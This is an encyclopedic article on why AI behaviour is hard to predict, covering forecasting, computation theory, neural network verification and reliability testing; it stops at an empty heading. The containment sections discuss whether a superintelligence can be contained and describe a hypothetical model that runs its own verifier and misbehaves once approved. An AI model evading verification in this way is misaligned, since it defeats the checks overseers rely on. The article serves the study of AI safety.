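# The unpredictability of AI systems in deployment, and when using them is justified

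## What it means to predict an AI system's behaviour

The predictability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the degree to which people can say beforehand what it will do. The term applies to every kind of AI, including chess engines, image classifiers, the software that steers self-driving cars and the large language models behind chatbots. Modern AI is harder to predict than most machines because engineers no longer write a rule for each situation. Instead, they train the system with an automatic procedure that adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well on a large set of examples. Its makers usually have to run the finished system to find out how it handles an input unlike any of those examples. Hospitals, armies and firms must decide whether to use the system before they have seen it at work.

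The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), announcing a study of military AI in *Mystery Machines*, noted "significant ambiguity" over what it means to call an intelligent system predictable. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, tie the term to the question of what an AI system will do. A forecaster can answer that question in several ways, some far easier than others. They might name the exact next action, estimate how often the system will do things of a certain kind, state a bound (something the system will never do), or predict the final outcome without any view on how the system will get there.

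### Four forecasts about a chess engine

IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows how much these forecasts can differ. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a discussion site about reasoning and AI, argues that IBM's programmers gave up the ability to foresee Deep Blue's exact moves when they created a program that played better than they did.

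Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its ultimate goals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) sets out a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. The step from being able to make the same decisions to being as smart is doubtful, because someone with a copy of the system and a fast enough computer could read off each decision in advance without being any smarter. The argument is better read as describing a limit on unaided human prediction, and only in domains where the system outperforms people. The domain must also be fairly complex.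 The best play in tic-tac-toe is common knowledge, so even a perfect player's moves are unsurprising.

Predicting how often a system will behave in a certain way is easier than predicting each action. *On Controllability of AI* says that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, although it expects them to do worst with very advanced systems in novel domains. Such a forecast can be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, and still be nearly useless. For example, if Deep Blue has twenty legal moves, an observer who gives each a probability of 5% is well calibrated but has learned nothing about chess.

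A LessWrong thought experiment adds a second player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that the observer assigned to Deep Blue's moves. The observer's forecast for any single move is therefore the same for both players, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good one that its search found and the observer missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So a forecast of the outcome can contain information that a forecast of the moves lacks.

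In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend, through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but confidently expects to arrive, because the friend is known to want the visitor to catch the flight, to plan well enough to manage it and to know the roads. If any of these were missing, the confidence would not be justified. Competence in particular is a matter of degree. Kasparov beat Deep Blue by 4 to 2 in 1996, according to a reader's comment on *Deep Blue*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI theory. He lost the 1997 match by 3.5 to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Nobody could have been sure of either result. It is safe to predict that an engine will win only when it is much stronger than its opponent, as today's engines are against any human.

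The remaining forecast, the bound, requires no knowledge of chess. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but does know that the program will not knock the board over. The novice can be certain of this because people have connected the program to the world in a way that only lets it output moves. If the same program had a robot arm, the forecast would need a different justification.

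### How a program can surprise its programmer

Unlike a chess engine, a language model doesn't even have a fixed list of legal moves. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "Tomorrow the forecast is for", it might give "rain" 60%, "snow" 30% and everything else 10%. The program then samples a token, meaning that it picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) notes that a given system will not always produce the same output from the same input, and sampling is one reason why.

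Uncertainty about individual tokens compounds quickly over a reply. If the most likely token had a probability of 90% at every step, a fifty-token reply would have about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of consisting entirely of the most likely tokens. The exact reply would then be nearly impossible to predict, even though the program explicitly computes the probability of each possible next token.

An AI system's behaviour is harder to predict when the system takes actions. Many AI systems only provide information and leave action to the user. *Keep the Future Human* uses the term "agents" for systems that take actions themselves, with varying degrees of user involvement. To turn a language model into an agent, developers surround it with a program that treats some of its output as commands, such as to search the web or change a file. The program carries out each command and adds the result to the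 model's next input. One chance difference in an early token can therefore lead the agent to a different web page, whose contents then affect every later step.

Developers can remove the randomness from sampling by always taking the most likely token. This makes the program deterministic, meaning that the same input yields the same output, apart from small numerical differences between machines. People may still be unable to foresee that output. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through the whole computation on paper. This is possible in principle, but the person would be running the program again, very slowly, rather than forecasting its behaviour. A modern processor performs a billion simple operations in a second or less, and a person doing one per second without sleep would need almost 32 years to do as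 many. A second computer could do this quickly, but only for inputs that somebody already has.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel disagreed in the journal *Science* in 1960 about whether a machine can produce anything that people have not put into it. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the popular assumption that it cannot. Checkers programs that learned from past games could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener conceded that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but warned that they might do so long after the machine had finished its task. Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied that a machine "is not a genie" and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer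 specified (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still thought Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

Samuel's and Wiener's positions are compatible on the narrow point of prediction. Samuel's claim is about where a machine's behaviour comes from, while Wiener's is about whether anyone can predict it in time. A program's instructions can determine behaviour that no one has foreseen, just as the axioms of geometry determine many theorems that no one who accepts the axioms has thought of.

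### Mistakes, reliability and explanation

An AI system's behaviour can be unpredictable without being wrong, as when a chess program plays a brilliant move that no grandmaster expected. Taddeo and colleagues therefore apply the term "predictability problem" to both correct and incorrect outcomes. They add that even if its designers made no mistake, a system may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted, and unforeseeable at the time of deployment. Wiener had already imagined such a case, in which the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and is bankrupted by the unsold bottles. In other settings, people welcome surprising results. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that original output is one of the reasons for using AI, and recommends forecasting a system's performance or safety instead of its full behaviour.

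Predictability also differs from reliability. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2019) defines reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, and predictability as a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. For example, a clock that is always ten minutes slow is unreliable because it never shows the right time, but its owner can still predict exactly what it will show.

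*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same separation with six imaginary self-driving systems. All six have the same average performance, 62.5%, over roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. One system's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a simple S-shaped curve with that single input forecasts its performance well. Another's depends on fog in the same way. Forecasting the last two systems' results would take a much more complicated formula, if they follow a pattern at all. Passengers can't tell these systems apart from the average alone. Knowing the road and the weather as well would let them decide when to ride in the first car, but would help little with the last.

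This is why a known fault can be safer than a rarer unknown one. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* contrasts two errors in a weapon's sensors. If testing has revealed that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to look for that error in battle. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people, and testing never revealed this, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting is over. UNIDIR calls unexpected failures of autonomous weapons "known unknowns" because they are sure to occur, but nobody can foresee what form they will take. In terms of the four forecasts, people may know that the frequency of failure is above zero and still be unable to predict what the next failure will be.

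Explainability concerns the reasons for a system's decisions, which people mostly ask for afterwards. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that when a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, the important question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, which is separate from whether anyone can now explain it. A visitor on the way to the airport, for example, can predict the arrival without being able to explain any of the turns. Engineers may also reconstruct in detail why a robot stopped at a kerb and still be unable to say where the next robot will stop. Explanations can help with prediction if they are true and identify a cause that will recur, but language models can produce human-sounding explanations that do not match what led to the output.

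### Technical and operational unpredictability

People may fail to predict what an AI system will do because they don't know enough about the system or about the environment it will operate in. *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR (Holland Michel, 2020), illustrates the difference with an autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. Suppose the drone is exceptionally reliable and its makers know very well how it responds to any given obstacle. It then has very little technical unpredictability, which is uncertainty about how a system will respond to a given input. The people who launch it still cannot anticipate exactly what it will encounter underground, so they do not know exactly what actions it will take. Uncertainty of this kind, which comes from not knowing what a system will encounter in use, is called operational unpredictability, and Holland Michel holds that all autonomous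 systems have some of it.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More laboratory testing of this drone would barely improve the forecast, but a rough plan of the tunnels would improve it a lot. Even without knowing the route, the operators can estimate the maximum distance the drone could fly from its battery capacity. If the tunnels resemble those of earlier missions, the operators can also estimate how often such flights produce a usable map.

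That "if" matters because the two kinds of unpredictability can occur together. In a flooded tunnel, the drone's cameras may pick up reflections that were not in its training. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations in which they trained or tested a system and those it meets later. After such a shift, the operators don't know the surroundings and can no longer be confident of how the drone will respond. The ICRC says more generally that predictability depends on a system's technical design, its environment, how it interacts with that environment and the complexity of its task.

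A system's context of deployment consists of its users, inputs, tools and surroundings, and the time span over which it operates. Contexts differ in controllability, which is how far the people deploying the system can know and fix them. A chessboard is close to fully controllable, because it has 64 squares and unchanging rules. An unmapped tunnel is far less controllable, and so is the context of a public chatbot, where millions of strangers may type anything.

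### Risk, uncertainty and the limits of a full forecast

Decision theorists distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes but not which one will happen, as with a fair die, from uncertainty in the strict sense, where they do not know the probabilities either. AI systems often involve both. When a language model samples its next token, the probabilities are stored in the computer's memory, so the situation is one of risk. But nobody knows the probability that an agent running on the same model will delete something valuable during a month of work in a company's files. That depends on future requests and on documents nobody has read, and past frequencies are a guide only if next month resembles the last one. The principle of justified use bases the choice to use or decline AI on weighing benefits against harms in the given context. This requires some figure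 for the harms, so the principle is hardest to apply where the probabilities are unknown.

Full prediction is logically possible for at least some systems. If a program has a finite range of inputs, a table could in principle list its response to each one, or the probability of each response if the program samples. Rice's theorem, a result in computation theory, rules out a single method of full prediction that works for all programs, but it does not rule out fully predicting particular ones. In practice, the complete table can be too large to compute. If a system's behaviour depended on just fifty yes-or-no features of its surroundings, there would be more than a thousand trillion combinations, and a computer checking a million per second would need over 35 years to finish. Real surroundings have far more than fifty features. For many systems, full prediction is therefore logically possible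 but infeasible, and how far the best available forecast falls short of it depends heavily on the context in which people use the system.

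## What computation theory says about prediction

### Rice's theorem

Computation theory studies what programs can compute given unlimited time and memory. Its best-known result about predicting programs is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever prints a certain word, rather than properties of its text, such as how many lines it has. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

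The proof builds on Alan Turing's older result that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. The contrary program runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". When the contrary program is given its own text, H's answer is therefore wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

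No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever outputs X, where X might be a password or a launch command. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program P stops on a given input. We would write a wrapper that runs P on that input, hides anything P prints, and then outputs X. The wrapper outputs X exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

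X can also be an action that harms people. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, consider this case and conclude that no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether running the program will harm humans. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe an AI model that contains a copy of the verifier meant to approve it. The model runs the verifier on itself and, if the verifier approves it, misbehaves on at least one input.

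### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem does not make any particular program unpredictable. If a program's only instruction is to print "hello", anyone who reads it can see that it will never output a launch command. The theorem also permits a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". For example, a checker could approve only programs with no output instruction and return "don't know" for the rest. It would never be wrong, but it would approve almost nothing that people want to run. A cautious checker's practical value depends on how many useful programs it can approve.

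*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* draws a stronger conclusion from Turing's result and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, arguing that any AI powerful enough will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. The argument has some merit. A single program can be universal, meaning it can run any program it receives as input, and no algorithm can correctly predict what a universal program will do on every input. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code comes close to being universal. But the result assumes unlimited memory and time, which no real machine has.

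A computer with M bits of memory can be in at most 2^M different states. If it is deterministic, receives no new input, and is still running after 2^M steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Its halting problem is therefore decidable in principle. Melo and colleagues point out that this helps little in practice, since even one megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states.

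An ordinary neural network is easier to analyze because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input and then stops. If its input is L bits long, a checker can in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and inspect every output. A language model adds a loop, because it keeps producing tokens until it samples one that marks the end of the text, which might never happen. Developers therefore stop it after a maximum number of tokens. An agent calls the model repeatedly, which adds a second loop that needs its own limit. With both limits and a finite amount of outside input, every question about what the system could output is decidable by enumeration.

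For a language model that samples its tokens, enumeration would also have to cover the random choices. Such a model usually gives every token in its vocabulary at least a tiny probability, so unless developers block X, the answer would nearly always be that the model could output X. That answer would often be unhelpful, because people would want to know how likely X is.

Testing every possible prompt is in any case impossible in practice for a language model of ordinary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible prompts of just 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, and many models accept prompts thousands of times longer. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a computer that had tested a billion billion prompts per second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested about 10^116 of these 100-token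 prompts, or one in every 10^384.

However, a proof can cover a huge number of cases without checking each one. There are infinitely many pairs of even numbers, and a one-line proof shows that the sum of each pair is even. To predict a network's behaviour without trying every input, researchers need to find similar regularities in its structure.

### Proving properties of neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. A ReLU is called active when the sum is positive and inactive when it is negative.

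*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output, whose output always equals its input. Testing individual inputs could never establish this for all numbers, but it can be proved by considering two cases. For positive inputs only one of the ReLUs is active, and for negative inputs only the other is. In each case the network reduces to a simple formula, and a line of algebra shows that the output equals the input.

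The same method works for larger networks, but the number of cases can double with each ReLU. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here a solution is an input that violates the property, and a computer can check it by running the network once. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

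This limit applies to the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to check. The Reluplex algorithm searches for an input that violates the property being checked, while letting some units temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repairs these units one by one and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks use the speed and course of the aircraft and any intruder to determine whether the aircraft should turn or is clear of conflict and can continue. The researchers proved, for example, that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is sufficiently close and on a collision course.

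Many newer verifiers start with a range for each input and calculate bounds on the value of every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes a − b, and a and b each lie between 0 and 1, the calculated bounds are −1 and 1. These bounds are correct but loose if a and b are always equal, because the true result is then always 0. Loose bounds can still be enough to prove the property. If they are not, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates tighter bounds for each, until it proves the property, finds a violation or runs out of time. Rice's theorem permits cautious checkers like this, which can stop without an answer.

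An annual competition shows what sizes of network researchers now attempt. Eight teams took part in 2025, on 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,618 individual problems, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. Its networks vary widely in size:

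| Task | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying images with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifying images with the VGG-16 network | 138 million | about 150,000 |

Tools may not solve every problem in the set. In a typical image problem, the tool checks whether small changes to one given picture can change the network's answer, so even a successful proof covers only that picture and slightly changed versions of it.

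The largest language models whose size is public have around a trillion parameters or more. That is over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and more than ten million times as many as the vision transformers in the table, which are the closest to language models in design. AI may help narrow this gap. Over two months, two researchers had the coding agent Claude Code write Vibecheck, the tool that took second place in 2026. But a verifier also needs a precise definition of what to check. Engineers can define "sufficiently close and on a collision course" as limits on five numbers, but nobody knows how to define "harmful advice" as limits on a sequence of tokens.

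### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, theorists often argued that problems are hard by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

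OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in its running time is proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which grows more slowly than cn for any constant c above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core of another such algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both results have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

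Lower bounds that assume the ETH are therefore no longer justified. One example is the bound that finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes time exponential in n. Such bounds may still be true, as Computational Complexity notes, but they would need a different proof. The same applies to any argument that network verification must take exponential time because the ETH holds. Verification is still NP-complete, since the proof of that result never depended on the ETH.

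The refutation does not make AI systems easier to verify in practice. The new algorithm applies to 3-SAT and its close relatives, and translating other problems into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the gain disappears. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, even on 3-SAT, OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility for any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind today's practical 3-SAT solvers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 verification competition, also uses that technique.

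Whether P equals NP remains open, but Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the answer might matter less in practice than people expect. If P ≠ NP, solvers could still work well on the problems people care about, and if P = NP, the algorithm that proves it could be too slow to use. A hospital or an airline that wants to know whether a verifier can handle its network will learn more by trying the verifier than from a proof either way.

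### Programs without shortcuts

Even when the input is known, a program's behaviour may be slow to predict. Some calculations have a shortcut. The formula n(n + 1)/2, for example, gives the sum of the first n whole numbers without adding them one by one. Other processes seem to have no shortcut, so the quickest way to learn the result is to carry out every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram named this computational irreducibility. His standard examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change colour step by step according to the colours of their neighbours. The rules fit on one line, yet some produce such intricate patterns that nobody knows a quicker way to find a distant row than to compute every row before it.

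Despite irreducibility, developers can run an AI system in a closed test environment and look at its output before it reaches anyone, although only for inputs they already have.

People can also predict some of a system's behaviour without predicting all of it. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy quotes, found that an irreducible process can be predictable at a coarser level of description. They built simplified automata that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the original ones without the small details. Similarly, an engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. Someone who asks a chatbot a question in Spanish can be almost certain that the reply will be in Spanish, even if they can't predict any of its sentences.

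Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding covers only particular automata, so it does not guarantee that a neural network has a simple large-scale description. To predict harm, such a description would also have to include whatever makes an output harmful. A reply to a nurse's question about a drug can have the expected topic, length and tone and still give a dose ten times too high.

### Predicting a smarter system

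Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction assumes that anyone who can predict a superintelligence's decisions must be as smart as it is. That assumption is false for someone who can run a copy of the system, so the proof applies at most to unaided prediction.

Even unaided people can predict easy decisions. When a chess position has only one legal move, a beginner knows what the best player in the world will do. The contradiction therefore arises only if the person can predict every decision. At most, the proof shows that the person will fail to predict some decisions, and it gives no reason to think that the dangerous ones are among them.

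It also does not rule out forecasts of outcomes, as Yampolskiy accepts. Arbital's contributors use the term "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for being unsure what a smart program will do but confident of the result. A related idea, Vinge's Principle, is that anyone who designs an agent smarter than themselves must approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggest that the designer may still be able to foresee the consequences by inspecting the design.

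That suggestion works best when the designers specify the goal. A chess engine's programmers know that its goal is to win, because they defined winning. Developers of a language model know what they trained it to do, but they can't tell from its weights which goals, if any, it will pursue in an unfamiliar situation. Greater capability then makes the outcome harder to predict, because the system would be better at achieving an unknown goal.

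Setting bounds on what a system can do requires less knowledge of it than predicting what it will do. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposes first excluding whatever the laws of physics forbid. An Arbital article gives the example that no chemical reaction without radioactive ingredients turns lead into gold, however clever the chemist. Such bounds are only as good as people's knowledge of the domain. Chemistry is well understood, but the same article notes that human psychology is complicated and has often surprised people. It would be rash to assume any firm limit on what a very capable system could persuade people to do.

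The proof does not establish Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". A system can be safe in some respect even if its choices are unpredictable. For example, an insulin pump with a mechanical stop that limits hourly delivery cannot exceed that limit, whatever dose its software calculates.

### Checking any system or building a checkable one

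Alfonseca et al. and Melo et al. start from the same theorem and reach nearly opposite conclusions. Alfonseca et al. (journal version, 2021) conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They define containment as a control strategy that stops the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. They assume that the machine can simulate any program and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world.

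Much of the difficulty comes from the second half of that definition, which requires letting the machine run otherwise. A strategy that only has to prevent harm is easy to compute, because it can block everything. Many cautious strategies fall between blocking everything and perfect containment, and these block all harmful programs along with some harmless ones. Rice's theorem does not rule them out, but it leaves open how much useful work they would allow.

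Alfonseca and colleagues consider restricting the machine to programs that people can verify, as engineers do for train scheduling. They reject the idea because a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language, have powerful sensors and work on problems such as epidemics and poverty. The theorem does not support this judgement about usefulness, and programmers write easily checked programs in general-purpose languages every day. Alfonseca and colleagues also observe that people use smartphones with no proof that an app won't set off a disaster, and are confident "for all practical purposes", but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

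Melo and colleagues reply that developers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can choose which ones to build. Developers could start with a finite set of components proven to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could build an unlimited number of systems this way, all certain to have the property. Melo and colleagues see this as support for the AI researchers Tegmark and Omohundro, who hold that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable general AI.

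One proposed design is a filter. A program called a judge examines each output before release, and if the judge rejects it, the system releases a harmless, pre-approved output instead. Provided that the model and the judge always stop, no rejected output can be released, even if nobody can predict anything about the model. The proposal also requires every system to stop within a fixed number of steps, which a simple counter around an agent's loop can enforce.

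The step limit achieves less than the filter. It makes questions about the system decidable, but deciding them may take longer than the age of the universe, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always stops can still be misaligned. The filter gives a guarantee that developers could use today, but Melo and colleagues call the judge the main practical difficulty. A judge is easy to write for some properties, such as whether a number lies between 0 and 1, but for others it faces the original problem again. If an AI system outputs a program, for example, Rice's theorem implies that no judge can always decide whether the program is harmful, so the judge can be safe only by rejecting programs it can't verify. An AI coding assistant with such a judge might have to withhold much of its best work.

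### What a proof covers

A proof about an AI system relies on a specification, which states exactly what the system must or must not do, and a model of the world, which is the set of assumptions about the machine and its surroundings under which that statement holds. The proof itself cannot establish that either is correct, so it can be flawless even when the specification or the model is wrong.

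A specification can be too weak for its purpose. Melo and colleagues describe an image classifier whose designers force its output to lie between 0 and 1, so that people can read it as the probability that a picture shows a cat. This guarantee holds for every picture, but it does not make the probability accurate, since a classifier that always returned 0.5 would also satisfy it. Even in pure mathematics, somebody has to compare the formal statement with its intended meaning. When OpenAI published its Lean proof against the ETH, Szeider checked whether the Lean statement expressed the intended result and found that it did, with a slightly weaker bound on the running time.

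The model of the world can also be wrong about the computer that runs the network. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but real chips round numbers. Ladner and colleagues report that, for inputs extremely close to the edge of a property, small numerical details of how the network runs can determine whether it violates the property. The competition's organisers fixed the software version and the type of processor to make their results reproducible, but an airline's hardware may round differently.

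Larger errors come from outside the computer. The proof about the aircraft networks shows what advice they give for each combination of speeds and positions in their input. It assumes that those numbers are accurate. If a faulty sensor places a nearby intruder many miles away, the network may advise the aircraft to hold its course, as the theorem guarantees for a distant intruder. Engineers have to test sensors in flight to learn how often they fail this way.

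## How far testing can forecast behaviour in use

When nobody can prove how a system will behave, people test it on a sample of inputs and count the failures. This works well for common failures. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose in 50 of 1,000 test conversations, its true rate of wrong doses is probably close to 5%. But the failures that most worry a hospital or an airline are usually far rarer, and a test may find none of them.

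### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a system fails on each input with probability p, independently of the other inputs. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so after n independent tests with no failure, the upper bound is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three.

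A developer who tests 10,000 prompts and finds no failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. This means if the true rate were higher, a test of this size would have shown at least one failure more than 95% of the time. It does not mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test.

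Now suppose the true failure rate is one in a million. The probability that the 10,000 prompts show no failure is 0.999999^10,000, or 99%. If people then use the system 100 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. This is consistent with the rule of three, because the test ruled out only rates above 3 in 10,000, which would be 30,000 failures a day. To be 95% confident that a system fails at most once per N uses on average, a developer needs about 3N trials without a failure. For this system to average at most one failure a day, that means about 300 million prompts.

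These figures also assume that testers notice every failure. If a grader overlooks half of them, the rate of noticed failures is p/2, and the bound on p doubles to 6/n.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft engineers encountered this limit decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10^-9 per hour). This is less extreme than it looks, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

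In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to observe such a rate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy running continuously would take 1.14 million years on average to fail once. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

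Littlewood and Strigini calculate the probability that a system will run for another s hours without failing after it has already run for t hours without failing. They assume that the failure rate is constant and that, before testing, engineers consider all rates equally plausible. The probability is then t/(t + s), so after 1,000 hours without failure, the system has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, engineers would first have to observe the system running without failure for just as long, which is about 114,000 years.

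Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, so Littlewood and Strigini examine what else could justify confidence. They first consider the developer's record. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which is useful but far below what the aircraft requirement demands. Developers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. In experiments, this helped much less than it would have if the versions failed independently, because an input that makes one version fail is often difficult for the others too. The same concern applies when developers use one language model to check another.

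Testing also lets programmers find and repair faults, but with diminishing returns. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to appear early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply add the test hours from before a repair to those from after it when they estimate reliability. Retraining an AI model raises the same problem because it can change behaviour that earlier tests covered.

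According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars, though the target is less demanding. In the United States, about 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

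That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish before the cars go on sale that they are safe, as measured by deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to assess safety by that measure. Even the 170.7 million miles that Waymo had driven without a human driver by the end of 2025 came from use rather than testing beforehand.

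Language models are easier to test in one respect, because these calculations depend on the number of trials and a developer can run many prompts at once. In Butler and Finelli's example, an aircraft system handles ten inputs a second, and testers who could also check only ten a second would need over a million years. For a system that handled one input a month, the same testers would need 16 days. A chatbot developer can run the three million prompts needed to rule out failure rates above one in a million, but a popular chatbot receives far more prompts than that every day.

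### Test cases that resemble use

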